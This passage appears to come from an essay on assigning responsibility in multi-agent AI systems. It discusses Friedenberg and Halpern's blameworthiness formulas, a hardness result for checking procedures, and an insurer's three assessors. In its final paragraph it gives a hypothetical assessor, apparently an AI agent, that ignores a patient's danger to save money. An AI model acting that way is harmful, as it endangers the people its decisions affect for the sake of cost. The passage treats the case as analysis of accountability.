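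The same paper shows that no method can efficiently check every procedure for gaps as the number of agents grows, unless P equals NP (that is, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve). This doesn't excuse the insurer from checking its procedure, because its three assessors cast six yes-or-no votes between them, which gives only 64 combinations.

These formulas don't measure attributability or answerability, because they include nothing about an agent's character or reasons. They are closest to causal responsibility, which *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes from an actor's duties, legal liability and moral responsibility. Friedenberg and Halpern call their measure blameworthiness, but accept that it matches at best one of the ways people use the word "blame".

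The formulas are still useful for the overseer's third task. They can rule some parties out, since many philosophers think an agent is accountable only for what it could have avoided, and they can divide a bill among those who are accountable on other grounds. But they can't supply those grounds. For example, they would give the same score to an assessor that misread the patient's file and one that ignored her danger to save money, provided the overseer used the same beliefs and costs for both.
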